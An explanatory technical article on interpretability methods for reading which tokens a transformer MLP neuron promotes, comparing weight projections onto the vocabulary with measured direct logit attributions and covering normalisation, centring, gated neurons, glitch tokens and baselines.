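# Reading what a neuron contributes to a token prediction, from its weights and from its measured activations

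## How a neuron's output becomes part of a token prediction

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the vector from which the model will predict the next token.

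Interpretability researchers, who study how language models work internally, want to know which tokens a given neuron makes more or less likely. They can read the neuron's fixed vector from the model's weights and compare it with the vocabulary, without running the model. Or they can run the model on real text and measure what the neuron adds. The two methods can give different results because of the steps between the neuron's output and the token's probability.

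### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer maintains one long vector, with 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 model and thousands in large ones. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an output and adds that output on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer it equals

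$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l} \left( \text{attn}_l + \text{mlp}_l \right)$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $\text{attn}_l$ and $\text{mlp}_l$ are the vectors that the attention layer and the MLP layer of block $l$ added at this position.

Each layer only adds to this sum, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some neurons do this, because they found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

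### What one neuron adds

In its plain form, an MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Here $x$ is a normalised copy of the residual stream. The function $g$ may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smooth function similar to ReLU. Examples of the latter are GELU, $g(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Swish, $g(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$.

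A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector in the middle, taken after the nonlinearity. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$. Their dot product with $x$ measures how strongly the stream points in one particular direction, and $g$ turns that measurement into the neuron's activation $a_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ holds its output weights $w_i$, a vector as long as the residual stream. Writing the second multiplication out column by column gives

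$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

which is the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use to credit single neurons with parts of a prediction. There is no approximation in it. If the model has bias terms, they add one more constant vector, which belongs to no neuron.

Ferrando and colleagues give the nonlinearity $g$ as the reason to split the layer into neurons rather than some other set of directions. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the hidden vector before $g$ and undoing the rotation in the next matrix would change what the layer computes. In a purely linear layer, the output would stay the same, so no coordinate would be special. The nonlinearity makes a single neuron more likely to mean something on its own, but doesn't guarantee it. The sum above holds whether or not individual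 neurons are meaningful.

### Gated neurons

Many recent models use a different MLP layer, which comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated layer has three weight matrices, so each neuron has two vectors on its reading side, the gate weights and the input weights. In the variant called SwiGLU the activation is

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x)$$

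and GeGLU puts GELU in the place of Swish. The output side stays as it was: the neuron still adds $a_i\, w_i$ to the stream.

Shazeer tested these layers on filling in missing text, cutting the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. The log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. He offered no explanation for the improvement. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models now use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use GeGLU.

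A gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which changes how to read its output weights. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, and a plain GELU or Swish neuron's can fall only slightly below zero. Suppose a gated neuron's gate weights give a reading of 3 and its input weights a reading of −2. Swish turns the 3 into about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7. The neuron then subtracts about 5.7 times its output weights from the stream, which lowers the score of every token those weights would promote. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that even a weakly negative gate reading matters, because Swish then returns a small negative number and flips the sign of the product.

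Reversing the signs of both the input weights and the output weights of a gated neuron leaves its behaviour exactly the same. Two models could therefore compute identical predictions while one stores $w_i$ and the other stores $-w_i$. This means the output weights alone don't determine which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. They define an axis, and the sign of the activation determines which way the neuron pushes along it.

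### Normalisation

Because layers keep adding to it, the residual stream tends to grow, and a layer that read it raw would have to cope with inputs of very different sizes. Transformers therefore normalise. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

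In this formula, $m(x)$ and $\text{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the coordinates of $x$. The gain $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling does the useful work and the centring does little. Their RMSNorm drops the mean and the shift, and for a vector with $d$ coordinates it reads

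$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number when a vector's mean is already zero. In the RMSNorm paper's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

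The denominator in either formula is the normalisation scale, a single number for each position. It depends on the whole vector, and therefore on the text and on everything the layers have added at that position. Doubling every coordinate of $x$ also doubles the scale, so the output does not change, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The output therefore depends on the direction of the stream but not on its length.

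In the usual design, called pre-norm, each layer normalises its own copy of the stream before reading it, so the stream remains a plain sum. The model normalises the stream itself only once, after the last block and before it computes the scores.

### Logits and probabilities

The unembedding is a matrix with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, 50,257 rows in GPT-2. The dot product of $u_t$ with the normalised final stream is the logit $z_t$, the token's score. One can say that a token reads the stream along its row. Softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

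$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Now add the same constant $c$ to every logit. Each exponential becomes $e^{z_t + c} = e^{c}\, e^{z_t}$, the factor $e^{c}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{c}\, e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{c}\, e^{z_v}} = p_t$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities.

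A single logit therefore can't be interpreted by itself. If a neuron adds 5 to one token's logit, that token's probability may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on what the neuron adds to the other logits. The difference between two logits, $z_t - z_v$, equals the logarithm of $p_t / p_v$, so raising it by 1 multiplies the odds of $t$ against $v$ by $e$, about 2.7. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason to analyse logit differences rather than absolute values.

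### Direction, activation and scale

With all the steps in place, one can write the final logit as a sum over everything that ever entered the stream. Call these pieces $c_k$: the embedding, the output of each attention layer, the contribution $a_i w_i$ of each neuron in each MLP layer, and any biases. For a model with RMSNorm,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{s} \sum_k (\gamma \odot u_t) \cdot c_k$$

where $s$ is the final normalisation scale at this position. All the pieces share the same $s$, and so do all the tokens. The share of neuron $i$ is

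$$\frac{a_i \times \big[(\gamma \odot u_t) \cdot w_i\big]}{s}$$

The bracket comes from the neuron's fixed direction and gives one number per token in the vocabulary. It contains only weights, so it doesn't change after training. (The gain $\gamma$ is also a weight, and one can fold it into the unembedding; LayerNorm's mean subtraction allows a similar step.) The activation $a_i$ depends on the context because the neuron computes it from what the stream holds at that point. The scale $s$ also depends on the context, and on all the other components as much as on this neuron.

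A weight projection multiplies the unembedding by a neuron's output weights without running the model on any text, so it includes the direction but not the activation or the scale. Two neurons with identical output weights therefore project to the same list of tokens, even if one is active on every second token and the other is so rarely active that it hardly ever affects predictions. A measured direct contribution, also called direct logit attribution, uses all three factors.

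Formulas in the literature often omit the scale. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, write a neuron's direct logit attribution as activation times output weights times unembedding, without dividing by $s$. This does no harm when comparing two neurons at one position, because both would be divided by the same $s$. It can mislead when comparing across positions or texts, because an activation of 2 contributes less to the logit where $s$ is larger.

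The formula covers only the direct route from neuron to logit. Later layers read the neuron's output from the stream as well and change their own outputs in response, and attention layers can carry it to later positions. To study such reactions researchers intervene on the model:

- An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another input, and records how the output changes.
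- The direct effect of a neuron is the change in output when its contribution disappears and no later layer may react.
- The total effect is the change in output when the neuron changes and everything downstream may react.

Even a neuron in the last MLP layer has one indirect effect on the prediction, because its output affects the scale $s$ that divides every other contribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes this indirect effect in the total effect and excludes it from the direct effect by holding the scale at its original value.

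### Models that do not use the plain sum

Adding up all layer outputs with equal weight is still standard (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Attention Residuals*, 2026), but some prominent models depart from it. The mildest departure is in Gemma-2, which passes each MLP output through a further RMSNorm before adding it to the stream (*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, 2026). A neuron's contribution in Gemma-2 therefore has a second scaling factor, which depends partly on the other neurons in its layer.

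*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change. These models keep several parallel residual streams, the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and update them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $F_l$ is the layer, $A_l$ blends the streams into its input, $C_l$ distributes its output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all three partly from its current input. A neuron's output thus gets a context-set weight from $C_l$ when it enters the streams, and further weights from every later $B$. How much the mixing matters seems to depend on depth. In the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that $B_l$ stays close to the identity matrix, meaning almost no mixing, in layers 22 to 42, with more mixing below. So the plain sum should be a better guide for late neurons than for early ones, at least once one has accounted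 for $C_l$.

*Kimi K3* (2026) presents a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that uses the Attention Residuals of Chen and colleagues, in which each layer reads a mixture of earlier outputs, weighted by a learned attention step. In all three designs a neuron's output weights are fixed, but the context affects its contribution to the prediction through more than its activation and one final scale.

### A toy model

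The standard case can be worked out by hand in a toy model. Its residual stream has four coordinates, and its final normalisation is an RMSNorm with a gain of one in every coordinate and no $\epsilon$. The vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "London" and "the", which read coordinates 1, 2 and 3 respectively. No token reads coordinate 4. At the position of interest, neuron A has an activation of 2 and neuron B has an activation of 3.

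| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding row of "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unembedding row of "London" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unembedding row of "the" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output weights of neuron A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output weights of neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Final residual stream | 8 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The final residual stream in the last row already includes what both neurons added to it. The rest came from the embedding and other components.

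## Projecting a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary

The crudest weight projection takes the dot product of a neuron's output weights with every row of the unembedding and sorts the tokens by the result. For neuron A of the toy model, "Paris" gets 2, "London" gets 1 and "the" gets 0. The neuron promotes "Paris", but the positive score for "London" is misleading, because only differences between logits matter and 1 is exactly the average of the three scores. This error is easy to correct, as are errors from ignoring the final normalisation layer, but much of the early work skipped at least one of these corrections.

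### From the logit lens to neurons

This line of work began in 2020 with *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist that introduced the logit lens. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed its input tokens and to compute its output logits, and nostalgebraist described it as a dictionary between tokens and vectors. The model uses this dictionary only at the two ends of the network, but the logit lens applies it in the middle. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final stream. The result was often a sensible guess at the next token, and the guesses moved towards the model's actual prediction from layer to layer.

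The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A model whose layers each rotated the whole residual stream before doing anything else could make the same predictions as GPT-2, while the lens decoded its intermediate vectors into nonsense. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. Layers add to the stream, so the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the existing vector as it is. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one big one. On a sample text, however, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found no interpretable logit-lens predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

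The logit lens still requires running the model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied the same multiplication to weights. It started from the observation that an MLP layer is almost a key-value memory, which compares a query with a set of keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. The layer's input $x$ is the query, a neuron's input weights are the key $k_i$, and its output weights are the value. The activation $g(x \cdot k_i)$ is the weight on that value. The only difference from a standard neural key-value memory is that the activations need not sum to one.

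Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. They multiplied each value by the output embedding and applied softmax, which yields a probability distribution for every neuron. They warned against taking the probabilities literally, since the activation rescales the value and makes the distribution sharper or flatter. In their model, the activation doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, because the model uses ReLU, whose output is never negative. The method also assumes that all layers share one embedding space, an assumption they called naive.

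*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) explicitly separates the two factors in a neuron's contribution to a token's logit. These are a static score, the dot product of the neuron's value with the token's embedding, which is the same for every input, and a dynamic coefficient, the neuron's activation, which depends on the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues also changed the earlier interpretation of values, arguing that a value promotes a concept more than it predicts any particular next word. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens, and another has "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

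Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to every weight matrix in the model, including the attention matrices and the neurons' input weights. Input weights need an extra argument, because a neuron uses them to read the stream and doesn't add them to it. Let $E$ be the embedding matrix with one column per token, and let $E'$ be a matrix that undoes it, so that $E E'$ is the identity. Then, with $x$ and $k$ as row vectors,

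$$x\, k^{\top} = (xE)\,(E' k^{\top})$$

The first factor on the right is the stream expressed as scores over tokens, and the second is the neuron's key expressed the same way. In this view, a neuron responds when the stream contains the tokens that its key ranks highly. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of $E$ for $E'$, although the pseudo-inverse would be the natural choice. They did this because people look at only the first few dozen entries of a list of 50,000 tokens, and under the pseudo-inverse those entries represent the whole vector poorly.

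The technique is now routine. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary projection as one of six families of methods for identifying what a component does.

### What it costs to ignore the normalisation

Dar and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their analysis because "normalization changes only magnitudes and not the direction of the update". This is true of the division by the standard deviation, but the mean subtraction and the learned gain can both change a vector's direction. Elhage and colleagues, whom they cite for the simplification, claimed only that LayerNorm can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a variable scaling (Transformer Circuits Thread). Merging keeps the effects of the mean subtraction and the gain, which are lost when LayerNorm is left out.

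Leaving out LayerNorm causes a moderate error. In an appendix, Geva and colleagues projected every GPT-2 neuron's output weights with and without LayerNorm and compared the top 30 tokens from each projection. On average, 64.5% of the distinct tokens across the two lists appeared in both, which corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. Random vectors gave an overlap of about zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that normalisation does not change the promoted concepts.

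That is probably right for naming a theme, since a list of drinks is still recognizable after losing six or seven of its 30 entries. The missing entries matter more when checking whether a neuron promotes one specific token. Dividing a vector by a positive number can't change the order of the tokens in its projection, so the other parts of LayerNorm must have caused the differences, and those parts can be accounted for without running the model.

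### Folding in the gain

For any vector $y$ that arrives at the final normalisation layer's gain $\gamma$,

$$u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot y) = \sum_j u_{t,j}\, \gamma_j\, y_j = (\gamma \odot u_t) \cdot y$$

so one can multiply the gain into the rows beforehand and treat the normalisation layer as having no gain at all. Nothing about the model's predictions changes. LayerNorm's shift $\beta$ contributes $u_t \cdot \beta$ to each token's logit. That number is the same on every text and belongs to no neuron, so it becomes a bias on the logits, and the projection leaves it out.

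If the toy model had a gain of (0.5, 2, 1, 1) instead of all ones, neuron A's score would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 for "Paris" and 2 × 1 = 2 for "London". "London" would then score higher, even though the raw projection ranks "Paris" first.

A common shortcut is to pass the output weights through the model's own final normalisation layer and then multiply by the unembedding. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) defines the logit lens this way and describes its use on static neurons as well as on hidden states. The shortcut handles the gain and the mean correctly. It also divides the weights by their own standard deviation, which doesn't affect the order of the tokens but removes the difference between strong and weak neurons. The main problem is the shift $\beta$, which the model adds once per prediction but the shortcut adds to every neuron's weights. As a result, tokens that $\beta$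 favours can appear near the top of the lists for unrelated neurons.

Implementations differ in how they store the gain. Gemma models store the gain minus 1, so the factor to fold in is the stored value plus 1. Gemma-2 also applies a normalisation layer to each MLP output, and that layer's gain has to be folded into the output weights as well.

### Removing the mean direction

In a model with LayerNorm, the mean subtraction comes before the gain. The mean of the coordinates of $x$ is $(\mathbf{1} \cdot x)/d$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, so subtracting it amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix:

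$$x - m(x)\,\mathbf{1} = P x, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

$P$ removes the component of $x$ along the all-ones direction. Because $P$ is linear, applying it to the sum of all contributions gives the same result as applying it to each contribution and then summing. We can therefore apply $P$ to a neuron's output weights directly, by subtracting their mean from each weight.

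In a LayerNorm model, a neuron with an output weight of 5 in every coordinate has no effect on the prediction. LayerNorm removes its entire contribution before the unembedding, and adding a constant to every coordinate doesn't change the standard deviation, so the normalisation scale stays the same. Later layers can't respond to the neuron either, because they also normalise the stream before reading it. Yet for two tokens whose folded unembedding rows sum to 2 and −1, the uncorrected projection gives 10 and −5, which wrongly suggests a strong preference. *Further comments*, in the notes for the widely used Python library TransformerLens, which is for inspecting language models, makes the general point that a stream in a LayerNorm model effectively has one dimension fewer than its length suggests.

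RMSNorm models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen have no such step, so the all-ones direction is not special. In these models the scores of 10 and −5 would be real, and this correction would introduce an error.

### Centring the unembedding

A neuron that raises every token's logit equally doesn't directly affect the probabilities. Subtracting the average unembedding row $\bar{u}$ from every row makes such a neuron project to zero. This subtracts the same amount, $\bar{u} \cdot w_i$, from every token's score, so the model's probabilities don't change. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for the library's older model class, says the reason for this centring is to make it harder to be misled by components that raise every logit equally.

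Centring subtracts the same amount from each of a neuron's token scores, so it never changes their order, but it can change which ones are positive. The step can be skipped when looking only at the ten highest tokens. It is needed for a statement that a neuron "promotes 3,000 tokens and suppresses the rest", and for comparing one token's score between two neurons.

This average is easy to confuse with the one in the previous step. LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of a single vector (768 in the smallest GPT-2), whereas this step averages each coordinate over the 50,257 tokens. The two are also easy to mix up in code, because TransformerLens stores the unembedding with one column per token, while the original GPT-2 weights have one row per token. Averaging over the last axis therefore gives the mean over tokens in TransformerLens but the mean over coordinates with the original weights.

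### The full projection

With $U$ as the unembedding, one row per token, and $V$ as the number of tokens, the complete weight projection of neuron $i$ is

$$r_i = C\, U\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, P\, w_i, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{V}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

From right to left, $P$ removes the mean direction (omitted for RMSNorm models), $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ applies the gain, $U$ converts the result to token scores, and $C$ subtracts the average score. The order of $P$ and the gain matters because centring the unembedding rows over their coordinates before folding in the gain would remove a different direction from the one LayerNorm removes.

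Multiplying a token's score by the neuron's activation and dividing by the normalisation scale gives the change in the token's logit relative to the average token. For example, a score of 0.5, an activation of 4 and a scale of 10 give an increase of 0.2.

One then lists the tokens at both ends of the ranking. Papers often print only the top 10 or 30, a habit from ReLU models, where activations are never negative. In a gated neuron, a negative activation reverses the list, so the bottom tokens may be the ones the neuron usually promotes. Even when the activation is positive, the bottom of the list can be the informative part, for example when a neuron suppresses one narrow group of tokens and affects the others about equally.

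The original toy model uses RMSNorm with every gain equal to one, so the unembedding rows only need to be centred. The average of the three rows is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Subtracting it from the row for "Paris", for example, gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0), whose dot product with neuron A's output weights is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1.

| | "Paris" | "London" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, raw | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron A, centred | 1 | 0 | −1 |
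| Neuron B, raw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B, centred | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron B's score is zero for every token because every token's unembedding vector is zero at coordinate 4, but the neuron can still affect the prediction by changing the normalisation scale. In a real model, a neuron like this would have small nonzero scores, and sorting them would still produce a top ten, which might even appear to have a theme. Printing the size of the scores next to the tokens, or at least their standard deviation over the vocabulary, helps a reader see when the differences in a ranking are too small to matter.

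### What a positive score does and doesn't imply

The sign of a token's score does not always show whether the neuron raises or lowers that token's probability. Geva and colleagues (2022) wrote that a positive score increases the probability and a negative score decreases it, but their derivation treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant. Although the denominator is the same for every token, it changes when the neuron's contribution is added.

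The exact condition is short. Suppose the tokens have probabilities $p_v$ before the neuron's contribution, and the neuron then adds $c_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. The new probability of token $t$ is

$$p_t' = \frac{p_t\, e^{c_t}}{\sum_v p_v\, e^{c_v}}$$

so the probability rises only if $e^{c_t}$ exceeds the average of $e^{c_v}$ over all tokens, weighted by how likely each of them already was. For simplicity, let neuron A add its raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 directly to the logits. If the three tokens were equally likely beforehand, "London" falls from 0.33 to about 0.24, despite its positive raw score. If the context had already ruled out "Paris" and left "London" and "the" at 0.5 each, "London" would rise to about 0.73.

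Centring doesn't solve this. The centred score of "London" is zero, yet its probability fell in one context and rose in the other. A centred score compares a token's score with the average over the whole vocabulary, counting every token equally, however rare. That is a reasonable convention when there is no text to supply the probabilities. Centring doesn't change the difference between two tokens' scores. Neuron A raises the odds of "Paris" relative to "London" in every context where its activation is positive.

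### Dot product or cosine similarity

The model computes logits with dot products, so a projection meant to describe the neuron's effect on the logits should use them too. However, a dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on how well the neuron's direction lines up with a token's row. If one token's row points in the same direction as another's but is twice as long, it gets twice the score from every neuron. Tokens with long rows therefore tend to appear at the top or bottom of many neurons' lists, including those of neurons that have no special connection with them.

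Cosine similarity divides the dot product of $w_i$ and $u_t$ by the lengths of both vectors. Dividing by the length of $w_i$ rescales all of one neuron's scores equally, so it affects only comparisons between neurons. Dividing by the length of $u_t$ can change the order of tokens in a neuron's own list. Cosine similarity is suited to finding the token whose direction a neuron matches most closely, as when searching for neurons dedicated to a single word, but it doesn't give the size of the logit change.

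A cosine is useful because its chance level is known. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights alone to score how strongly any component that writes to the stream aligns with any component that reads from it. For two single vectors, this score is the absolute value of their cosine, and if one of them points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared cosine is exactly $1/d$. GPT-2's stream has 768 dimensions, so a typical chance cosine is about 0.036. But the top token in a list has the highest of 50,257 cosines. If the unembedding rows pointed in independent random directions, that highest cosine would be roughly 0.15 even for a neuron with random output weights. Real unembedding rows are far from independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a cosine of 0.1 or 0.15 for the top token is weak evidence that the alignment is more than chance.

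Centring affects cosines more than dot products. A component common to all rows shifts every token's dot product equally, but with cosines it also changes each row's length and can outweigh the differences between tokens. GPT-Neo is an extreme case because its embedding rows share such a large constant offset that cosines between uncentred rows give almost no information about which tokens are related.

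### Glitch tokens

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occurred in its training text, usually because the vocabulary was fixed first, on a different collection of text. These undertrained tokens clutter weight projections. Researchers call them glitch tokens because models can behave strangely when one appears in a prompt. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

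A possible explanation is the training gradient, which Katz and colleagues give at each logit as $p_t - 1$ for the token that actually came next and $p_t$ for every other token. A training step therefore moves the correct token's row towards the current normalised stream $y$, and moves every other token's row away from $y$ in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. The rows of tokens that never come next only move away, all from roughly the same average vector, until the tokens' probabilities are so small that the updates fade out. These rows should end up sharing a direction, even though the tokens have nothing else in common.

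A neuron whose output weights point against the average residual stream will then have glitch tokens at the top of its list, and one whose weights point along it will have them at the bottom. The first neuron does raise those tokens' logits, but the increase has no practical importance when their probabilities are close to zero in every ordinary context. A reader who sees a list of usernames and code fragments may also see a theme that isn't there.

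Cosine similarity can help or hurt here. If the glitch tokens have long rows, dividing by length reduces their scores. If a row is very short, dividing by its length magnifies whatever small random direction it has left. Centring first avoids the second problem, because a row near zero turns into approximately $-\bar{u}$, which has an ordinary length. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do it in this order. They rank tokens for attention heads rather than neurons, mainly in GPT-2, and for each token they use

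$$\frac{u_t - \bar{u}}{\lVert u_t - \bar{u} \rVert}$$

They found that dividing by length pushed down less interpretable tokens, and that centring beforehand preserved the statistical properties connected with how likely the model is to produce each token. The same procedure has not yet been shown to work as well for neurons. A more direct remedy is to drop, before sorting, every token that doesn't occur in a large sample of ordinary text. The remaining scores are still true logit changes, but this step requires some text, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

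### Tied and untied embeddings

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix for input and output. Many larger models have untied embeddings, with separate input and output matrices. The early papers could refer to projecting into "the embedding space" because GPT-2 has only one. In an untied model, the projection has to use the output matrix. Multiplying by the input matrix also produces a ranked list of tokens that may look plausible, but the resulting numbers aren't logits.

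Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices makes the interpretation a little harder. When an early GPT-2 neuron's top tokens are "coffee" and "tea", the neuron may be raising the chance that "coffee" comes next, or it may be adding a signal to the stream that the text has just mentioned coffee, for later layers to use. Both cases can give the same list because the matrix is shared. Folding in the gain separates the two matrices slightly, since the gain applies only at the output. One should fold it into a copy of the matrix, because changing the shared matrix would also alter the input embedding.

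The method also requires the step from the final stream to the logits to be linear, apart from the normalisation. Dar and colleagues point out that BERT, RoBERTa and T5 have a small nonlinear network there, so the projection has no exact justification for those models.

### A change of defaults in TransformerLens

For years, most people who computed weight projections didn't have to think about folding or centring, because TransformerLens did both automatically when it loaded a model. Multiplying the unembedding by the output weights therefore gave the corrected projection. This changed with version 3, which *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced on April 17, 2026. Earlier versions rebuilt every model in the library's own transformer code. The new loading route, TransformerBridge, instead wraps the implementation from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and leaves its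 weights unchanged.

The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. The old loading function still works in version 3 and still processes the weights, so existing notebooks are unaffected until someone switches them to the new route. The same multiplication then runs without an error but returns tokens in a somewhat different order, with a different zero point. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading restores the old behaviour by folding the normalisation into the following weights, removing the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, and centring the unembedding.

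TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the call for the logit lens and for direct logit attribution, and warns that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions". Raw weights give correct attributions if one applies $\gamma$, $P$ and $C$ by hand, but not if one uses a formula written for processed weights. The call changes the weights in place, so restoring the raw weights requires reloading the model. The documentation advises against making the call twice.

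Two quick checks show whether a script is using processed or raw weights. After processing, the final normalisation layer has no separate gain, and the average of the unembedding over the vocabulary is zero in every coordinate, up to rounding. These checks are also useful for older results, since two published token lists for the same neuron can differ simply because only one was computed with the gain folded in.

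## Checking whether a weight projection can be trusted

Even a vector of random numbers gives a list of top tokens, and people easily see themes in lists of words. A coherent token list therefore means little until one knows how often meaningless vectors produce lists that look just as coherent, which control experiments and statistics can establish. Later layers are harder to account for, because they may transform a neuron's output before it reaches the unembedding. This mostly affects neurons in the first half of a model.

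### Random baselines

The usual control is to project random vectors in the same way as the neurons' output weights. Geva and colleagues (2022) drew these vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the real output weights. The results show what the vocabulary contributes by itself, for example through tokens with long unembedding rows.

Comparing a neuron with random vectors doesn't account for what the neurons in its layer have in common. If they all write partly along one direction, they will share some top tokens and all score better than the random vectors, even though the theme of those tokens isn't specific to any one neuron. A stricter control is to compare the neuron with randomly weighted sums of the layer's neurons, which keep the shared direction but blend the individual neurons.

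Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a control of this kind for activations. For each neuron in one GPT-2 model, they found the most correlated neuron in a model trained from a different random start, then subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of that second model's neurons. One can build the same control from output weights. If random mixtures of a layer's neurons give token lists as coherent as those of single neurons, the theme in a neuron's list is a property of the whole layer rather than of that neuron.

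A simpler option is to shuffle the entries of a neuron's output weight vector. This destroys the vector's original direction but keeps its length and the sizes of its individual weights, including any unusually large ones.

### Matching top tokens with trigger texts

Geva and colleagues ran an early test in 2020 that needed no human judges. If a neuron detects a pattern and promotes the token likely to come next, its top projected token should match the token that follows the text that activates it most. Their model was trained on Wikipedia articles and had 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons each and a vocabulary of about 270,000 whole words. For each of the 65,536 neurons, they found the position with the highest activation across all training sentences and compared the next word with the neuron's top projected token.

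In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%, while a word picked at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time. That baseline is too low, because some words are more common than others, both as next words and as top tokens. If "the" followed 5% of the trigger texts and was the top token in 5% of the projections, the two would both be "the" by coincidence 0.25% of the time. Pairing each neuron's top token with another neuron's trigger text would give a better baseline. However, the near-zero rate in the lower layers suggests that such coincidences were rare there.

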